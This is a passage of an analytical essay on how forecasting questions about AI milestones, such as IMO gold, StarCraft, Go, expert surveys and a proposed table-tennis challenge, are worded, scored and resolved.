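A forecaster gains more for being right about something his opponent thought unlikely. After an update of one bit, an observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano first proposed an update of that size but withdrew the suggestion after a reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question.

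Christiano separately forecast a 4 per cent chance of an AI solving the hardest problem. He knew that a program could win gold without doing so, since some years have a low cut-off and several problems that suit computers, and he wrote in advance that such a win would change his views less. A former IMO silver medallist commented that in 2015 a specialized program might have scored 35 without being able to solve the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics. Ten years later, general-purpose models scored 35 in much the same way, failing to solve the sixth problem, which was again in combinatorics.

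The original terms came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public call to build an AI that could win gold. Its organizers wanted the program to be open-source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the prediction fail even if the technical ability existed, and his 16 per cent was the probability that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano made a narrower prediction, that an AI built before an IMO would win gold at it.

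This difference had no practical effect for more than three years, until traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, began to argue about it. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader said a gold-level score by a new OpenAI model on the 2024 problems should count if the model had not seen them. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said only the 2025 IMO could now decide the bet.

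He eventually published detailed terms on the market's page. They covered most of what people argued about that July:

- The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. If nobody disclosed the running time and the design seemed to benefit from a great deal of computing, Christiano would assume that it had taken longer.
- It could generate many proofs, but it had to choose one to be marked, and there was no partial credit.
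- The software, the computers and the settings all had to be in place before the contest, and nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. It could divide its computers among a hundred approaches if the system itself chose between them.
- Christiano would accept the company's own marking if it looked defensible.

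The fourth condition is a sensible answer to the problem of parallel attempts, because it lets a system use all the computing it has but stops people from picking the winner afterwards. However, the terms do not limit cost or the number of companies that can try. If a hundred companies each had an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one would probably succeed.

Christiano was willing to accept a company's marking, so OpenAI's result could count without the IMO's approval. It was harder to check whether OpenAI had adjusted its system, but he had promised to give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest. The market was above 80 per cent in January 2025, fell to 45 per cent by July, and jumped to 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement. It later resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

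Other markets had conditions that the same achievement did not satisfy. A market with $1 million in trades, listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, required either the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate AI Mathematical Olympiad prize to show that an AI had won. In late trades, a share that would pay a dollar if the answer was "no" sold for 99.9 cents, so someone could have been right about AI reaching gold in 2025 and still have lost money. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) covers only programs whose code is public, and neither company's was.

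### Programming contests and a forecasting cup

Programming contests leave little room for arguments about marking, because a computer runs each submitted program on test data and scores it. In the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. This was a stronger kind of result than an IMO gold, because the system finished ahead of every human team.

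OpenAI's system competed in a separate track for AI, not for the title. It had the same problems and five hours as the students, and the contest's judges scored its programs the same way. According to OpenAI, two of its models generated solutions and one of them chose which to submit. This is another form of choosing the best of several attempts, which a human team with one computer can do far less. The margin was only one problem, and the human team could have closed it on a better day.

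In July 2025, an OpenAI program also competed against leading human programmers in Tokyo, at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. They had ten hours for a single optimization problem, in which a better program can always earn more points until somebody finds the best possible answer. Przemysław Dębiak of Poland won, and OpenAI's program came second. Because several entrants could not tie on full marks, the contest could separate the best human from the machine, which the 2026 IMO could not do. OpenAI sponsored the event, as IBM had sponsored Kasparov's 1997 match, but automatic scoring left a sponsor little opportunity to influence the result.

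In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, in which people and programs forecast the same real events. The scores depend on what actually happens, so the marking is independent of the entrants. But luck also affects the scores, so a single season is weaker evidence of skill than a long record. A program can also reconsider every question each day, which few people with jobs have time to do.

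## How forecasters worded these milestones and how their questions resolved

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". By 1968 no program played near the champion's level, and historians count the forecast as a failure.

Simon and Newell's forecast made an exception, though, if the rules barred computers. FIDE awarded its title only to players who came through its own events, so a defender of the forecast could have argued that the exception applied. Nobody needed that argument in 1968, because programs were too weak for the rules to matter. It would have mattered in checkers, where the federations refused to sanction Chinook's title match after the program had qualified. The forecast leaves unclear whether such a ban would void it or whether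 it should then be judged by playing strength.

David Levy, a strong player who later drew up the rules for Kasparov's 2003 match, made a narrower forecast in 1968. He bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7.

Levy's terms were much easier to judge. They named one person, who had money at stake and so had good reason to accept a match and try hard. A reigning champion may not know about a bet on him. But Levy was well below the champion's standard, so his bet could only show whether programs had reached the level of a strong master.

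### One StarCraft match and two questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy. In its question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, 258 people forecast when an AI would achieve an "impressive defeat" of a StarCraft II professional. The answer was 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa. The forecasters' median date was 8 August 2019, and they gave only a one-in-four chance that it would happen before 29 January that year.

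The win came even earlier, because DeepMind had played the games against MaNa on 19 December. Dating it by the day of play would have made the answer five weeks earlier.

The word "impressive" is harder to apply than a date. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, wrote that people generally found AlphaStar's achievement impressive, but that many observers thought it had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. He considered this mostly correct. Someone who agreed could have argued that the win was not impressive in the sense that mattered. To prevent this argument, a question writer has to replace the adjective with something people can check, such as a minimum score or a limit on speed.

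The Metaculus user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) opened a stricter question on 17 November 2019, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* It closed four years later, and in December 2023 Metaculus resolved it as later than 30 November 2023, as the 154 forecasters had come to expect.

MaNa's defeat would probably not have been enough for this second question. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), he seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 professional circuit. DeepMind had called him one of the ten strongest Protoss players, but Protoss is only one of the game's three races. A question about a "top-10" player therefore needs to specify a ranking list and a date.

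The second result is weak evidence that programs remained unable to beat the best players, because few people were trying. Scientific American reported in 2019 that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and its StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar had not been able to beat the best player in the world. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, was not convinced and thought the program was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. But the question opened only a few weeks after DeepMind, which had the strongest program, declared itself finished, so forecasters were mostly predicting whether another laboratory would take up the project.

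A forecast can avoid this problem by referring to what a program can do. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) reviewed his February 2019 prediction that within a year AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series, with any combination of races and on any maps. He had assumed that DeepMind would add no restrictions except on the camera. If DeepMind also limited AlphaStar's actions, he still thought this outcome more likely than not.

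Irpan specified the opponent, the length of the series, the maps and the machine's controls. DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions, so his first forecast no longer applied. By November he had lowered his second from about 55 per cent to 45. In July he had also expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in its anonymous online games, a prediction he later called "rather decidedly wrong". He had assumed that DeepMind would announce such a test only if it already knew the result.

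His forecast for February 2020 had a different weakness. If no professional played AlphaStar under those terms, nobody could show whether it could beat them all.

### A Go question that opened after the games

Adrian (2015), another Metaculus user, opened a question about Go, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, on 22 December 2015. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, a professional, in October, but DeepMind did not publish the result until five weeks after the question opened. The question closed on 1 March 2016, eight days before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, with the community forecast at 90 per cent. It resolved "yes" on 15 March, the day the match in Seoul ended.

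The question remained valid because it specified "in 2016." If Adrian had instead asked when an AI would first beat a professional, the true answer would have been a date before the question opened. Metaculus describes a similar case on its help page. A user asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026, not knowing that it already had, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

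The resolution date in March suggests that the administrators relied on the games against Lee, though this is not certain. If Metaculus had dated the win over Fan by its publication, as it did for AlphaStar, the question could have resolved "yes" on 27 January.

The wording also required AlphaGo to beat only one professional, and "beat" could mean winning a single game. If a forecaster gave AlphaGo a 37 per cent chance in each of the five games in Seoul, treated the games as independent, and assumed that no other games mattered, the chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 per cent. The chance of winning the match, which took at least three wins, would be only about 27 per cent. The community's 90 per cent was therefore compatible with expecting Lee to win the match.

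### What the experts were asked in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They responded in May and June 2016, a few weeks after the match in Seoul. Among other questions, they forecast when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, with each task assigned to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

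| Game | What the AI had to do | People asked | Median wait | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Defeat the best players, "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played" | 42 | 17.6 years | early 2034 |
| StarCraft II | Beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen | 24 | 6 years | mid-2022 |
| Poker | "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 37 | 3.6 years | early 2020 |
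| Atari games | Outperform professional game testers on all of them, using no game-specific knowledge | 38 | 8.8 years | early 2025 |
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best human players | 39 | 3 years | mid-2019 |

The 17.6-year forecast for Go was about how efficiently programs learn. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's life. The program in their question would have to reach the top with about one two-thousandth of AlphaGo's practice, so the forecast doesn't mean that the experts had failed to notice AlphaGo.

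The poker wording is much looser. "Well enough" could mean as well as an ordinary professional, who can win a single tournament because luck plays such a large part. It could also mean playing better than everyone else at the event, or actually entering and winning. These readings could give dates several years apart.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This avoids the problem with the top-10 StarCraft question, since a task can be feasible when nobody is working on it. But outsiders can rarely tell what a laboratory could do in a year, so they can confirm feasibility only once somebody has done the task.

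### How later surveys changed the dates

For the late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" to make the forecasts easier to judge. The new condition is harder to meet because somebody has to choose to do the task and then announce it.

Because this change made the condition harder, an earlier date in 2019 than in 2016 meant that respondents had become more optimistic. A later date was ambiguous, since they might have become more pessimistic or might have been allowing time for a laboratory to attempt the task. The date moved earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The date for Angry Birds moved about two years later, from 2020.6 to 2022.8, although respondents in both years expected it sooner than any other task. Few laboratories had much reason to work on Angry Birds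 by then, so this date may be a poor measure of how hard the game is.

Median dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Each person gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the researchers fit a curve to them. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve, and reanalysed the 2016 answers the same way. The median date for Atari was early 2025 by the first method and late 2033 by the second; for poker, the dates were early 2020 and mid-2021.

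Zhang and colleagues counted the poker task as met in July 2019, when Pluribus's results were published, and concluded that the 2016 respondents' forecast was about two years too late. Under the original method, the forecast was only about six months too late. The conclusion also requires accepting that Pluribus was good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although it had not played in a tournament.

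Their other success was Atari. In March 2020, DeepMind published results for Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on the Atari games. Five or six months earlier, the median forecast in Zhang and colleagues' survey had been 2024.

Zhang and colleagues judged that only these two of the 2016 tasks had been met by 1 January 2022. The 2016 respondents' forecasts implied about four, with a 95 per cent range of one to seven, so the difference could be chance. The comparison also overstates the respondents' over-optimism, because they forecast what would be feasible, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted what somebody had achieved.

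Zhang and colleagues dropped the poker task in 2019 because Pluribus had met it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey that instead kept all 32 tasks from 2016, whether or not the organizers thought AI had achieved them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

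Keeping the list fixed stops the organizers' verdicts from affecting the comparison. But a respondent who believes AI has already done a task has to answer "zero years" or assume the question means something harder. So a future date may mean that respondents had missed the news, or that they read the task more strictly than the people who had declared it done.

### How disputed verdicts change a score

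In February 2023, about six and a half years after the first survey, a forecasting researcher scored the experts on all 32 tasks. Because the survey asked when each task would be "feasible", he allowed a year for a laboratory to build each system. He compared the experts' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He counted ten tasks as met and estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

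He measured their accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always said 50 per cent would get 0.25. The experts got 0.21.

Readers disagreed with several of his verdicts. He at first counted the StarCraft milestone as met because AlphaStar beat professionals more than half the time, but he changed his mind after a reader objected that it had not beaten the very best. Another reader thought the first verdict was reasonable, because AlphaStar had played under speed limits that were not in the survey's wording and might well have beaten anyone without them.

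The second reader had a serious point, because a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. But under the question's wording, the AI would see only a video of the screen, while AlphaStar read information directly from the game. A large laboratory may have found it easy to convert video into that information, but nobody had demonstrated play at that level from video.

The StarCraft verdict made no difference to the score, because the experts' probability at the relevant date was 50 per cent and the squared error is 0.25 either way. The verdicts on Atari and poker did matter. The experts gave the Atari task only 10 per cent, and the scorer, unlike Zhang and colleagues, counted it as not met. The experts gave poker 90 per cent, and he counted it as met. Reversing either verdict would raise that task's squared error from 0.01 to 0.81.

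| Verdicts | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|
| As scored in February 2023 | 0.21 |
| StarCraft also met | 0.21 |
| Atari also met | 0.24 |
| Poker not met | 0.24 |
| Atari met and poker not met | 0.26 |

With two defensible changes, the experts would have scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50 per cent every time. The score is this sensitive because there were only 32 tasks and the scoring method rounded the experts' probabilities to 10, 50 or 90 per cent. It is therefore too early to judge from this score whether these experts are good or bad forecasters. A larger set of questions would be more useful than further argument about StarCraft.

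### Who decides

In a survey, nobody has the authority to decide whether an event has happened, so people who score the answers can reach different verdicts. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can propose a question, moderators edit it, and only the site's administrators can resolve it.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators follow a reasonable reading of the text where they can, even if the question's author meant something else, and they normally ignore the background section. They may clarify unclear text while forecasting is open, but they try not to change its meaning for people who have already made forecasts. They may also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong.

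A question resolves as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened. Administrators annul a question if the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them, or if an assumption behind the question has failed. Until April 2023 they used "ambiguous" for both. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

Metaculus can appoint a resolution council of one or more people for its most important questions. The council picks the answer that best fits the question, which reduces the risk of an ambiguous result. Forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the event. The administrators of the Fredkin Prize had a similar role when they accepted Kasparov as champion, as did Christiano when he published terms for a bet he was party to.

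All of these arrangements depend on someone resolving the questions. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 259 questions on AI. The person who wrote many unresolved ones told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue questions within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. A search limited to resolved questions would have missed all of them.

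### Exact criteria and loose ones

Exact criteria can produce the wrong answer to the question people cared about. Dillon found one case where performance on a task had not improved, apparently because nobody had tried, and another where somebody had met the technical specification but not the requirement to submit the result to a journal. Both count against AI progress in the record, although the second would ordinarily be considered a success.

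Such cases may explain part of a larger pattern. Dillon counted 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the community's forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve "yes", but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5 per cent. Because AI questions are likely to succeed or fail together, Dillon took this as only weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. But forecasters may not have allowed enough for the extra requirements in a question, each of which gives it another way to resolve "no".

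Loose criteria tend to have the opposite effect when any one of many attempts can count. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* give a 98 per cent chance that an AI will beat a team of professional forecasters in a tournament before 2030. Yet *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals still beat individual AI systems as of May 2026, and had led by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments.

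These are compatible because a single AI victory is enough. Quarterly tournaments from July 2026 to the end of 2029 would give AI 14 attempts, and an independent 25 per cent chance in each would give a 98 per cent chance of at least one win. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, and AI systems are improving. A "yes" would not mean that AI had become the better forecaster, just as Deep Blue's win in the first game of their 1996 match did not mean that it was better than Kasparov.

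Equipment can also cause disagreement, even in a test with no opponent. Suppose two people bet on whether an AI model will score 90 per cent on a set of puzzles by a certain date. The model scores 60 per cent when run with the organizers' standard software and 95 per cent with its own developer's software. Unless the terms specify which software counts, both people can claim to have won.

### A better question about the world champion

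Table tennis is a useful example because no robot has yet played a reigning world champion. The question "Will AI beat the world table-tennis champion?" leaves out almost everything a judge would need to resolve it. The following terms would supply most of those details for the men's title, with a deadline of 31 December 2031.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Opponent | The man who holds the International Table Tennis Federation's world singles title on the first day of play, with no substitutes |
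| Number of games | Five matches within ten days, each the best of seven games; the robot has to win three matches |
| Rules | The federation's rules on the day the question opens, with any exceptions for the robot's body listed in the question |
| Preparation | The champion receives recordings of the robot's last ten matches a month beforehand |
| The robot | Any sensors and any reaction time; its makers may repair it during the series but not improve it |
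| Judge | The federation's umpires decide the points; three people named in the question, with no ties to either side, decide by majority whether everyone kept to the other terms |
| Date | The day of the robot's third win, provided that somebody publishes the result within a year |
| Withdrawal | Only completed matches count |

Several of these terms address earlier disputes. The rule on dates would have put AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018 instead of January 2019. Under the rule on withdrawals, the robot would not win if the champion withdrew because of illness, as Tinsley did in 1994. Because the robot may use any sensors, a "yes" shows only that it won. Assessing its tactics would need a second version of the question in which the robot reacts no faster than a person.

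Winning at least three of five matches is weak evidence that a robot is better than the champion, because an equally good robot would do so half the time. A forecaster who wants stronger evidence could require the robot to win all five, which an equally good robot would do only about 3 per cent of the time.

The most difficult case is the one in which no match takes place. Resolving the question "no" would treat a champion's refusal as a failure by the robot. Resolving it "yes" on the judges' opinion would count a win that never happened. It is better to ask two questions:

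1. Will the series take place by the deadline?
2. If it does, will the robot win?

If there is no series, the first question resolves "no" and the judges annul the second. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of the original event. A forecaster who puts the first at 40 per cent and the second at 70 per cent is giving a robot a 28 per cent chance of beating the champion by the end of 2031.

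The 70 per cent would not be a fair estimate of the robot's strength on an ordinary day, because its makers would probably wait to challenge the champion until they expected to win. At the deadline, the three judges could therefore also publish their own estimate of the best robot's chance against the champion. Nobody would be scored on this estimate, but historians could use it if the champion had refused to play.
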